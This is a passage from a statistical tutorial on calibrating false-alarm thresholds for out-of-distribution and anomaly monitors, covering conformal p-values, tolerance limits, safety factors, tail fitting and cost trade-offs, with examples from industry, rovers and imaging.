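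If the threshold is the highest score among 150 normal images, the designer can be only 78% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) makes this point about a factory inspection system, where lowering the target from 10% to 1% does not produce a 95% guarantee unless the designer also collects more images. Even a valid 95% guarantee fails for one calibration set in twenty, so a test may still show a false-alarm rate above the target.

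With more than 299 examples, the threshold need not be the highest score. If j of the n calibration scores lie above it, the chance that the false alarm rate exceeds 1% equals the chance of at most j successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability 1%. For n = 999, this is 2.9% for j = 4 and 6.7% for j = 5. To keep it below 5%, the designer should use the 995th lowest score instead of the 990th. This lowers the average false alarm rate from 1% to 0.5%, but the monitor will miss more OOD inputs.

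These calculations apply to a rank that the designer fixes in advance. A designer who wants to try several thresholds and then choose one needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. The standard tool is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, it guarantees for every threshold t that

false alarm rate at t ≤ share of calibration scores above t + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

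For n = 999 and δ = 0.05, the added margin is 4.3 percentage points. Nine of the 999 scores are above 2.0, so the bound at that threshold is 0.9% + 4.3% = 5.2%. Certifying a 1% rate with this bound would take more than 18,000 examples, even if no calibration score were above the threshold. The bound is loose because it adds the same margin at every threshold, although the measured share of scores above a threshold varies much less between samples in the far tail than near the median.

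### Conformal p-values

A percentile threshold gives only a yes or a no. A conformal p-value uses the same calibration scores but gives a number:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score)/(n + 1)

If none of the 999 calibration scores reaches 3.6, the new input in the running example has a p-value of 1/1,000, or 0.001. If three of them do, its p-value is 0.004. Flagging inputs with p ≤ 0.01 is equivalent to flagging scores above 2.0, because both rules flag an input when at most nine calibration scores are at least as high as its own.

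The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration scores. Every score higher than all the calibration scores gets this same p-value, which limits the use of p-values as severity grades.

For a normal input, the chance that p ≤ t is at most t, for any t. Bates and colleagues call this marginal validity because it holds only on average over calibration sets. They also construct adjusted p-values that, with a probability of 1 − δ that the designer chooses, are valid for a particular calibration set at every t simultaneously.

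The adjustment raises each p-value. With 1,000 calibration scores and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. An adjustment based on the DKW inequality would raise the smallest to about 0.04, so an input more extreme than the whole calibration set would not be flagged at the 1% level.

### Testing many inputs

If ten of 1,000 inputs are OOD, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate raises about ten false alarms. Even if it catches all ten OOD inputs, about half of its flags are wrong.

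The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, to a chosen level α. It sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most rα/m, and flags the r inputs with the smallest p-values.

Conformal p-values for different inputs are not independent, because they are all computed from the same calibration set. If its scores happen to be low, every new input gets a p-value that is too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below α on average, since this kind of positive dependence does not invalidate its guarantee.

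Other procedures fail, including Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of a batch to test whether it contains any OOD input. The method assumes that the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues calculated that, for large batches with three times as many inputs as the calibration set, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5% on average. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 72%.

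They also measured how many fewer outliers the adjusted p-values find, using isolation forests and a permitted false discovery rate of 20%. On credit card data, the ordinary p-values found 68% of the outliers and the adjusted ones found 61%. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the shares were 42% and 10%, respectively. However, the adjusted p-values kept the false discovery rate below 20% for at least nine in ten of the digit calibration sets, whereas with ordinary p-values it reached 27% or more in the worst tenth.

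The size of the calibration set also limits what the procedure can detect. With 999 calibration scores, m = 1,000 and α = 0.1, even the smallest possible p-value passes only if r is at least 10. The procedure therefore flags either no inputs or at least ten, so it cannot flag one OOD input alone, however extreme its score.

Another weakness is that people often change the threshold after seeing how many inputs it flags. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, give an upper bound on the actual share of wrong flags for every threshold at once, so the user can choose a threshold after seeing the results. They simulate the joint distribution of the p-values, which depends only on ranks and so is the same for every detector. In their experiments, this gave considerably tighter bounds than a DKW-type inequality.

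### Outliers in the calibration set

All of this assumes the calibration set contains only normal examples. Suppose nine of the 999 examples are OOD and score higher than all the normal ones. They take the top nine places, so the threshold becomes the highest of the 990 normal scores. The average false alarm rate drops from 1% to about 0.1%, but the monitor misses many OOD inputs it would otherwise have caught.

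Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a bound that covers this case. For n₀ normal examples and n₁ outliers in the calibration set,

average false alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F)

where F is the expected share of those outliers that score at or below the threshold. If the detector works at all, F is small and the rate falls below α. In the worst case every outlier has a low score, so F = 1, and the bound is α(1 + n₁/(n₀ + 1)). For nine outliers and a 1% target, that is 1.01%. A few outliers in the calibration set can therefore do little harm to the false alarm rate, and the danger is almost entirely in missed detections.

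The experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs as normal data and six other image collections as outliers, with a 1% target. In the table, "detections" means the number of outliers caught relative to a clean calibration set.

| Outliers in the data | False alarms, no cleaning | Detections, no cleaning | False alarms after removing the top scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 86% | 1.7% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 65% | 2.7% |
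| 5% | 0.4% | 51% | 3.6% |

A designer should not simply delete the highest calibration scores, because some of them belong to unusual but normal examples. The last column shows that the threshold is too low without them.

A safer remedy is to have a person check the highest scores and delete only the real outliers. Bashari and colleagues did this for the top 50 scores. The false alarm rate stayed at or below 1%, and at 3% contamination the monitor caught almost as many outliers as with clean data. Checking 50 randomly chosen examples and calibrating on those instead was useless for a 1% target, because 50 examples cannot produce a p-value below 1/51, or about 2%.

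### A redrawn reference set

The Beta calculation treats the classifier as fixed and varies the calibration set. But the classifier also depends on a finite sample, and a different sample would have given the same input a different score. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured this variation. They kept the threshold fixed, redrew the detector's reference set 200 times by sampling from it with replacement, and recorded the standard deviation T of each input's score. They call T the verdict instability.

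If the score s varies roughly like a Gaussian, the chance that an input ends up on the other side of the threshold t is

Φ(−|s − t|/T)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution below z. With a threshold of 2.0 and T = 0.1, a score of 2.1 has a 16% chance of changing sides, and a score of 3.6 has practically none.

For a detector based on the distance to the nearest class mean, T is approximately σ/√n_c, where n_c is the number of reference examples in the input's assigned class and σ is the spread of that class in the direction of the input. The full formula has a second term for detectors that also use a global mean. It has no adjustable parameters and explained 82% to 97% of the variation in measured instability across four image datasets.

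The number of examples per class was essential. One of the datasets, DermaMNIST, has seven kinds of skin lesion, with 80 to 4,693 reference images each. When Lee and Kang replaced each class's count with the average count, the explained share fell from 92% to 28%. For the same spread, a verdict on the rarest lesion is about 7.7 times as unstable as one on the most common.

Inputs with high scores, which lie far from the training data, had verdicts that were among the most stable, because these inputs tended to lie in directions in which the classes vary little. Setting aside the inputs with the highest Mahalanobis scores left the remaining verdicts 3 to 13% less stable, on average, than setting aside inputs at random. But a stable verdict can still be wrong, since a detector can make the same mistake every time.

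### Drift and dependent samples

If lighting, sensors or machinery change after calibration, new normal inputs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and the guarantee on the false alarm rate no longer holds. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) tested factory inspection thresholds set from as few as four normal images. With four calibration scores, the lowest possible target for the false alarm rate is 20%, so that was the target used. On test images with added noise, the actual rate was 34%.

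*Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026) gives a more extreme case. It compared two feature extractors for monitoring machines, setting both thresholds at the same percentile of reference scores. Over three machine runs, the false alarm rate on held-out normal recordings ranged from 0.05% to 16.6% for one extractor and from 2.1% to 4.6% for the other. An earlier version of the work had described this as a comparison at a fixed false alarm rate. It had also reported that one monitor flagged 859.5 times as many abnormal windows as normal ones, a ratio based on only four flagged normal windows.

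When calibration examples depend on one another, the set holds less information than its size suggests. At 30 frames a second, 999 consecutive video frames cover 33 seconds of driving, probably on one road in one kind of weather. For the calculations above, they count as far fewer than 999 examples. The same applies in factory inspection to images from one production batch or of one specimen, so the designer should count batches or specimens instead of images.

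*DANTE* (2026), a search for unusual signals in data from the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, set its threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from 150,000 vetted segments, covering about 50 days of observation. Even with a calibration sample this large, the threshold fixes the flagged share at 1% only within that sample. The paper notes that this does not by itself establish the false alarm rate on new data.

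Operators can correct for drift by monitoring the share of flagged inputs and recalibrating when normal conditions have changed. That share can rise because of drift or real anomalies, so someone has to inspect the flagged inputs before adding them to a new calibration set. Otherwise, real anomalies will raise the threshold.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

A single threshold can meet its target false alarm rate overall even when the rate differs widely between groups of normal inputs. Suppose half the normal inputs come from group A, with a false alarm rate of 0.2%, and half from group B, with a rate of 1.8%. The overall rate is 1%. If group B later makes up 90% of the normal inputs, the overall rate rises to 1.6%, although neither group's rate has changed.

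Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found this effect in image classifiers. The further they shifted the mix of classes in simulations, the further the false alarm rate moved from its 5% target. To fix this, they calculate a separate percentile for each class that the classifier predicts. The false alarm rate is then about the same in every class, so a change in the mix has little effect on the overall rate.

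Separate thresholds can also increase missed detections. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, trained a system to label healthy tissue and known kinds of damage in mouse liver images, and to flag anything else as OOD. Known damage generally scored higher than healthy tissue, so a single threshold that suited healthy tissue flagged much of the known damage as OOD.

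| Result (share of pixels) | One threshold | One threshold per class |
|---|---|---|
| Known damage flagged as OOD | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| OOD tissue labelled as known damage | 0.7% | 10.5% |
| OOD tissue labelled as healthy | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Graf and colleagues prefer the separate thresholds because known damage is likely to be more common than unknown damage, and because a pathologist would still look at tissue with the wrong damage label. For a monitor used only to detect OOD inputs, the same change would raise the missed detection rate from 1% to nearly 11%. The researchers tuned each version separately, so the two columns also use different percentiles (98.6 and 99.6), and the separate thresholds do not account for the whole difference.

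Thresholds can also be adjusted for groups other than classes. In *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói*, Germano and Campelo (2026) scored 22,605 bus trips in a Brazilian city by their autoencoder reconstruction error. Some bus lines always had higher errors than others, so with a single threshold they accounted for most of the alarms every day. The researchers then rescaled the scores within each line, or within each hour of the day, and flagged trips more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

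| Threshold rule | Trips flagged overall | Trips flagged on 22 March |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of all trips | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| Mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, all trips | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| Same rule after rescaling by hour | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Same rule after rescaling by line | 6.1% | 29.3% |

On 22 March the tracking system recorded only about an eighth of the usual Sunday data. Rescaling by line made that day stand out, while rescaling by hour was no better than using no groups, so the choice of groups matters. But the table doesn't show which rule best detects real service disruptions, because the problem on 22 March was with the data and Germano and Campelo had no records of real disruptions.

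Every group also needs enough calibration data of its own. Splitting 999 examples evenly among ten groups leaves about 100 for each, so with a 1% target, the actual rate in any one group could be anywhere from near zero to 3.7%. The rarest lesion in DermaMNIST has only 80 images, too few to set a 1% threshold.

### Choosing the percentile by workload

A designer can use statistics to reach a given α, but not to choose it. In practice, the choice often depends on how many alarms people have time to check. Germano and Campelo describe their 95th percentile as an inspection budget. It produces about 57 alerts a day, which an operator can review.

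Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory made a similar choice for the Mars rover Curiosity. In *Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring*, Sabzehi and Rollins (2024) trained autoencoders on four-second windows of driving data, such as wheel currents and suspension angles. They set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of the reconstruction errors to limit the number of windows that needed close investigation. A threshold at the 99th percentile would have flagged about ten times as many training windows.

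They then tested two versions on 850 metres of new driving. The first flagged six windows, five of which showed the rover dropping off a rock, while the sixth showed nothing unusual. The second version, which ignored acceleration, flagged 22:

- eight in which a wheel lifted off the ground
- six during a routine motor calibration
- five with heavy wheel slip
- one in which a wheel struggled against a rock
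- two with nothing unusual

None of these events endangered the rover, but drops and lifted wheels are easy for human reviewers to overlook. The six motor calibrations were planned, so an operator would have gained little from those alarms, even though Sabzehi and Rollins count them as correct detections. The 0.1% describes the training data and does not guarantee a false alarm rate on new drives, because the percentile came from training errors and neighbouring windows overlap by three seconds.

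## Multiplying the percentile by a safety factor

Some designers raise a percentile threshold by a fixed proportion. The rule is

τ = c × q

where q is the chosen percentile of the calibration scores, c is the safety factor and τ is the final threshold. In the running example q = 2.0 and c = 1.2, so τ = 2.4. An input that scores 2.2 would trigger an alarm without the factor but passes with it.

### Why designers add a margin

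One reason to multiply the percentile by a safety factor is that calibration data often understate how much normal inputs vary. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives an example from monitors that read the internal activations of language-model agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, the threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 normal scores, and the monitor flagged 14 of 75 normal test cases, or 18.7%. If the test data had resembled the calibration data, the false alarm rate would have averaged about 5%, with a 95% upper bound of 8.9%. The probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

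Thresholds for different groups of normal inputs can also differ by more than a typical safety margin. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) compares one threshold for all fishing vessels with separate thresholds for each vessel type and activity. For two groups that sailed in straight lines, the separate thresholds were 25% and 36% lower than the common one. For a group that moved irregularly with the currents, the separate threshold was 25% higher, so multiplying the common threshold by 1.2 would not have reached it.

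The other reason is that the far tail contains few scores. *Data-Driven Sparse Reconstruction Framework for Anomaly Detection in Smart Manufacturing Environment* tests thresholds up to the 99.9th percentile, using 355 normal vibration samples for one dataset. That percentile lies between the two highest scores, so a single odd sample can change it greatly. A designer can instead estimate a lower percentile, which has more scores around it, and multiply it by a safety factor. This reduces the sampling error but relies on an assumption about the shape of the tail.

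### When the cautious factor is below 1

A safety factor above 1 reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more OOD inputs. If missed detections are the main danger, a factor below 1 is the cautious choice. In the running example, c = 0.8 lowers the threshold to 1.6, which raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 2.5% if the tail is exponential.

In *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026) monitor simulated aircraft engines. A missed fault in an engine could be catastrophic, while a false alarm leads to an inspection. They accept that 63% to 80% of the flagged windows come from the part of an engine's life they labelled healthy.

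### What a factor of 1.2 does to the false alarm rate

The effect of a safety factor depends on how quickly high scores become rare. If the tail is exponential, multiplying the threshold by c raises the false alarm rate to the power c, so a factor of 1.2 reduces a 1% rate to 0.01^1.2, or 0.40%. If the tail follows a power law with index 3, the rate is divided by c³, so the same factor reduces it to 1%/1.2³, or 0.58%.

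Real scores can have thinner tails than either. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) fitted a gamma distribution to an autoencoder's reconstruction errors on normal driving data and found a shape parameter of 15. The table includes this distribution, and every row starts from a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Distribution of normal scores | False alarm rate with c = 1.2 | Equivalent percentile |
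|---|---|---|
| Power-law tail, index 3 | 0.58% | 99.42 |
| Exponential | 0.40% | 99.60 |
| Absolute value of a Gaussian | 0.20% | 99.80 |
| Gamma, shape 15 | 0.07% | 99.93 |
| Length of a 100-dimensional Gaussian vector | 0.000004% | 99.999996 |

The last row is so extreme because these lengths cluster tightly around 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The 99th percentile is 11.7, and multiplying it by 1.2 gives 14.0. Almost no normal input has a length between these two values, so the factor removes few false alarms. But the monitor misses every OOD input in that range.

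### Squared, shifted and negative scores

Changing the units of the score does not alter the effect of c, because q and τ change in the same proportion. Other changes to the score do alter it, even when they preserve the ranking of inputs. The table applies c = 1.2 to different versions of the running example's score s, assuming s is exponentially distributed.

| Score | q | τ | Threshold in terms of s | False alarm rate |
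|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.40% |
| s² | 4 | 4.8 | 2.19 | 0.64% |
| s + 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 4.4 | 0.004% |
| s − 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1% |
| s − 3 | −1 | −1.2 | 1.8 | 1.6% |

In the last row, the factor lowers the threshold instead of raising it, which increases the false alarm rate. This can happen with a one-class SVM, whose scores are negative inside the boundary. If ν is 0.001, at least 99.9% of the training scores are zero or below, and the 99th percentile of held-out scores may well be negative too.

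Isolation forest scores cannot exceed 1, so multiplying the percentile by a safety factor can raise the threshold above every possible score. If q is 0.85, a factor of 1.2 gives a threshold of 1.02 and the monitor never flags anything.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) uses a score for how well a flight state matches recorded data, from 0 for no match to 1. Unlike an anomaly score, it rises as the match improves. In one aircraft collision-avoidance dataset, allowing 10% false alarms put the cut-off at 0.9923. Dividing this by 1.2 would lower the cut-off to 0.83. But a designer who first converted the score to an anomaly score, 1 minus the match, would multiply 0.0077 by 1.2, which gives a cut-off of 0.991 on the original scale.

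### Mean plus k standard deviations

A more common way to add a margin is to set the threshold at

τ = μ + kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of normal scores. Adding a constant to every score no longer changes which inputs the monitor flags, and negative scores cause no trouble. But the false alarm rate still depends on the shape of the distribution.

*LIGHT-HIDS* (2025), which detects intrusions on computers, uses k = 2 with isolation forest scores. Sánchez and colleagues give k = 2.5 as an example for their engine monitor, and the maritime study uses k = 5. The table compares these values, and its fourth column gives the highest possible rate for any distribution, which is 1/(1 + k²) by Cantelli's inequality.

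| k | Gaussian | Exponential | Highest possible | Share flagged in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 5.0% | 20% | Not reported |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 14% | 1.5% to 3.7% of healthy engine windows |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.25% | 3.8% | 0.27% of vessel tracks |

Both reported shares are far above the Gaussian prediction and close to the exponential one, but this doesn't prove that the scores are exponential. The 108,220 vessel tracks had no labels, so some of the 292 flagged tracks may be real anomalies. Sánchez and colleagues computed their threshold from training errors, and some of their "healthy" engines may already have been wearing out.

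*Wind Turbine Fault Detection Through Autoencoder-Based Neural Network and FMSA* uses the 99.7th percentile of training errors as its threshold, which avoids assuming that the errors are Gaussian. It treats this percentile as equivalent to k = 3, but 99.7% of a Gaussian lies within three standard deviations on either side of the mean. Only 0.13% lies above the upper limit, so the equivalent percentile is 99.87, and the 99.7th allows about twice as many false alarms.

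Extreme scores also inflate μ and σ, which can hide the anomalies that produced them. Quartiles are less sensitive to extreme scores. *Warped Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2024) compared k = 2 with the boxplot rule, which sets the threshold at the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the distance between the upper and lower quartiles. On robot movements labelled by experts, the boxplot rule had an F2 score of 0.92, against 0.69 for k = 2. F2 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, and gives more weight to the second.

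### A higher percentile or a tolerance limit

With enough data, a designer can choose a stricter percentile directly. In the running example, setting the threshold at the 996th lowest of the 999 scores gives an average false alarm rate of 0.4%. This is the same rate that c = 1.2 gives with an exponential tail, but it requires no assumption about the tail.

*Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) tested the 95th and 99th percentiles of normal validation scores as thresholds, without a safety factor. For some models, the 95th percentile gave better results than thresholds chosen using labelled test data. The paper recommends adjusting the percentile based on operating experience.

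The firmer guarantee described in the previous section, known as a tolerance limit, directly addresses the risk that a calibration set is unrepresentative by chance. For 95% confidence, a 5% target needs at least 59 normal examples and a 10% target needs at least 29. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 independent normal cases in one set of web tasks, too few for either target. Multiplying the highest of the 23 scores by 1.2 would not give 95% confidence, because the effect of the factor depends on the unknown tail of the score distribution.

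A tolerance limit gives no information about missed detections. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes this about its own bound on false alarms and shows that comparing missed detection rates requires further assumptions about the scores.

### Fitting the tail

Some systems need false alarm rates so low that no calibration set is large enough. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers 100,000 sensor channels, each tested once a second. To average only 0.1 false alerts a day, each test needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 86 billion. If the readings are Gaussian, the threshold must be 6.8 standard deviations from the mean, which is 2.64 times the threshold for a 1% rate. If the tail is exponential, multiplying the 1% threshold by 2.64 would produce about 46,000 false alerts a day. Even in the Gaussian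 case, such a high threshold can miss slowly developing faults, so the paper recommends combining simple limits with checks on how long a deviation lasts and how fast it grows.

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate the tail beyond the available data. The peaks-over-threshold method uses only the N scores, out of n, that exceed a high level u. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution if u is high enough. This distribution has a scale b and a shape ξ, which the designer estimates from the N scores. The threshold for a target false alarm rate α is then

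τ = u + (b/ξ) × [(N/(nα))^ξ − 1]

or u + b × ln(N/(nα)) if ξ = 0, which is the exponential case. A positive ξ means a power-law tail, and a negative ξ means that scores have an upper limit.

Suppose 50 of the 999 calibration scores in the running example are above u = 1.5. With ξ = 0 and b = 0.31, the formula gives a threshold of 2.0 for a 1% target and 2.7 for 0.1%. If b is adjusted to keep the 1% threshold at 2.0, the 0.1% threshold is 3.1 for ξ = 0.2 and 2.5 for ξ = −0.2. With 50 scores, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, so these cases are hard to tell apart from the data.

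*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* tested peaks-over-threshold limits at a 0.1% target as well as the 1% target described earlier. At the 0.1% target, the false alarm rates on its four datasets with few features were 0.01%, 0.07%, 0.09% and 0.16%. The stricter target made little difference to detection on three of them, but on mammography data it reduced the share of anomalies caught from 34% to 20%.

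The standard fit also assumes that scores are independent. The gravitational-wave search *DANTE* computed scores from overlapping image patches and used a plain percentile to avoid assuming a form for the tail.

### Where published factors come from

Published reasons for a particular value of c are hard to find. The closest examples multiply something other than a percentile.

*A Deep Neural Network for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis* (2018) multiplies the highest score in a validation period by a factor between 1 and 2. The researchers took this rule from a domain expert and chose the factor that maximised F1 over the validation period. Unlike F2, F1 weights precision and recall equally. F1 is only useful for this if the validation period contains anomalies, but all five anomalies in their synthetic dataset were in the test period, so it is unclear how the validation period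 could determine the factor.

Using the maximum also makes the threshold depend on the amount of validation data. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of intrusion detectors, points out that a threshold set at the highest of n normal scores has an average false alarm rate of 1/(n + 1). In one test, using less validation data raised the median number of false positives from 2 to 464, although the detector and its test scores were unchanged. A fixed safety factor therefore multiplies a threshold with a different average false alarm rate whenever n changes.

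Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, sets the threshold by multiplying a theoretical value by three. Several networks each predict a range of likely answers, and the score is the share of their combined prediction that lies more than two standard deviations from the chosen answer. If all the networks agree perfectly, this share is about 5%, so the threshold is 15%. Valentin argues that this is a reasonable general compromise but does not test it on data.

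### Choosing c

A designer can base the factor on measurements instead:

1. Compute q from the calibration set for the target false alarm rate.
2. Collect normal examples from days, sites or devices that contributed nothing to training or calibration.
3. For each new day, site or device, measure the share of examples that score above q. If these shares are close to the target, keep c = 1.
4. Otherwise, find the threshold t that brings the worst share down to the target, and set c = t/q.
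5. Count the calibration scores above t, and report the percentile that t amounts to.
6. If any examples of anomalies are available, check how many of them the new threshold misses.

Suppose the designer of the running example scores 500 normal inputs from each of three new sites. At the worst site, 3% of inputs score above 2.0, and the 496th lowest score is 2.4. Using 2.4 as the threshold gives an average false alarm rate of 1% there, so c = 2.4/2.0 = 1.2. If three of the 999 original calibration scores are above 2.4, multiplying by 1.2 is roughly the same as using the 99.7th percentile. Another team can apply that percentile to a different score, but multiplying that score's threshold by 1.2 might change the false alarm rate by a different amount.

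In steps 4 and 6, the designer can take candidate thresholds from the scores instead of trying a series of round factors. *Improving the Reliability of Anomaly Detection for Encrypted OPC UA Traffic* (2026), which monitors industrial network traffic, tests only thresholds just above the score of a false alarm or a correctly detected attack. Moving up to the next threshold removes at least one of these, so the designer can see how many more attacks are missed with each reduction in false alarms.

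A designer with data from only one site can still measure variation between days, though not between sites. Germano and Campelo did this with one of their rules for bus trips by setting each day's threshold from the scores of the other days.

Even three new sites are a small sample. If a fourth is the same kind of site as the first three, there is still about a one in four chance that it needs a higher threshold than any of them.

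## Trading false alarms against missed detections

Normal data are enough to set a monitor's false alarm rate but not to estimate its missed detection rate, which depends on how OOD inputs score. Suppose a monitor flags inputs that score above 2.4, and there are two kinds of OOD input. Scores for the first kind follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Scores for the second kind are also Gaussian, with the same standard deviation but a mean of 2.2. The monitor misses 7% of the first kind and 60% of the second. Its false alarm rate is the same in both cases, and more normal examples would not reveal the difference.

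Missed detection rates vary widely on real images too. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports that thresholds with a 5% false alarm rate missed between 60% and 96% of OOD inputs in the OpenOOD benchmark. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reports a range of 32% to 91% with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

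### What each error costs

Decision theory gives a rule for choosing the threshold that minimizes expected loss. Let π be the share of inputs that are OOD, C_FA the loss from a false alarm and C_miss the loss from a missed detection. Let f₀(s) and f₁(s) be the densities of the score s among normal and OOD inputs.

Flagging an input costs C_FA if it turns out to be normal, and accepting it costs C_miss if it turns out to be OOD. Among inputs with score s, normal and OOD ones occur in the proportion (1 − π)f₀(s) to πf₁(s). Flagging is therefore cheaper on average when

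f₁(s)/f₀(s) > (C_FA/C_miss) × (1 − π)/π

The left side is the likelihood ratio, how many times as common the score is among OOD inputs as among normal ones. If one input in 1,000 is OOD and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the right side is 999/100, or about ten. The monitor should then flag scores that are at least about ten times as common among OOD inputs as among normal ones.

This rule amounts to a single threshold if the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, but it may not. For example, normal inputs with 1,024 features are extremely unlikely to have a Mahalanobis distance near zero, so the rule might flag very low scores as well as very high ones.

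A designer with only normal data can estimate f₀ in the rule, but not the density f₁ or π, because nobody has seen the OOD inputs yet. The consequences of a false alarm are often easy to estimate, for example as ten minutes of an operator's time. The consequences of a miss can range from nothing to a crash, which is one reason some designers add severity grades.

### Ten OOD inputs among 10,000

Suppose the monitor in the running example receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 10 are OOD, and that it catches 8 of those at a threshold of 2.0 but only 6 at 2.4. Raising the threshold from 2.0 to 2.4 lowers the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.4% if the tail is exponential.

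| Threshold | False alarms a day | OOD inputs caught | OOD inputs missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100 | 8 | 2 | 7% |
| 2.4 | 40 | 6 | 4 | 13% |

Most flags are wrong at either threshold because normal inputs outnumber OOD inputs by 999 to 1. The higher threshold nearly doubles the share of flags that are right, but it also doubles the number of misses. Each day, it raises 60 fewer false alarms but misses two more OOD inputs, so it is better only if a miss does less harm than 30 false alarms.

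The better threshold depends on the base rate π. If 100 of the 10,000 inputs were OOD and the monitor flagged the same proportions of OOD and in-distribution inputs, 45% of flags would be right at the lower threshold. The higher threshold would then prevent about 59 false alarms and add 20 misses, so the break-even point would fall from 30 false alarms per miss to three. Two sites that use the same monitor and weigh misses against false alarms the same way may therefore need different thresholds.

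### From an alarm budget to a percentile

Since designers rarely know π or f₁, many start from an alarm budget, as Germano and Campelo did for bus trips. If operators can check 50 of 10,000 inputs a day, the monitor can flag 0.5% of them. Most of the flagged inputs will be normal, so the threshold is close to the 99.5th percentile of normal scores.

The exact percentile is slightly higher, since some of the flags will be OOD inputs. With 999 calibration scores, a threshold at the 995th lowest would produce about 50 false alarms a day, and the OOD inputs caught would push the total over the budget. A threshold at the 996th lowest would produce about 40 false alarms, for a total of about 46 flags if the monitor also catches six OOD inputs.

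A budget avoids the unknown terms in the cost rule, but it still implies a judgment about how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm. An operator who chooses a threshold of 2.4 over 2.0 to save time is acting as if a miss were less serious than 30 false alarms, whether or not anyone has considered that figure.

The budget can also fail when detection matters most, such as on a day when a broken camera produces 500 OOD inputs. If the monitor catches 60% of them, there will be about 340 flags that day, 300 of them from the camera. A system that flags only the day's 50 highest scores would stay within budget but miss at least 450 of the 500.

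### Choosing a threshold with examples of trouble

A designer who has examples of what can go wrong, such as blurred images or photographs of unfamiliar objects, can pick the threshold that works best on them. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how well such thresholds work on problems other than those used to choose them. Their monitors had to reject out-of-model-scope inputs, which are images that a classifier got wrong.

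The experiment tested 24 monitors, using three normal datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers), two networks for each dataset and four scores for each network. Two of the scores used the network's features: the Mahalanobis distance, and a method that checks whether a new input falls outside boxes drawn around the training features. The other two, softmax confidence and the energy score, used the network's class scores.

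Each monitor faced nine threats, one at a time. Three were collections of images from new classes. Three were changes of conditions: extra brightness, pixelation and blur. The last three were adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make the classifier fail. For every monitor and threat, Dang and colleagues compared four sets of images for tuning the threshold:

| Tuning set | Normal images | Images of the target threat | Images of the other eight threats |
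|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only | Yes | No | No |
| Normal and target | Yes | Yes | No |
| Normal and others | Yes | No | Yes |
| All | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They split the normal and target images in half, so that no image served for both tuning and testing.

Initially, the threshold was the one with the highest F1 on the tuning set. In 116 of the 864 runs (24 monitors × 9 threats × 4 tuning sets), this threshold rejected every test image. This can happen when errors are common in the tuning set. Suppose 70% of the tuning images are errors. Rejecting every image gives a precision of 70% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.824. A threshold that catches 75% of the errors with 90% precision has an F1 of 0.818, so the threshold that rejects every image is chosen over it.

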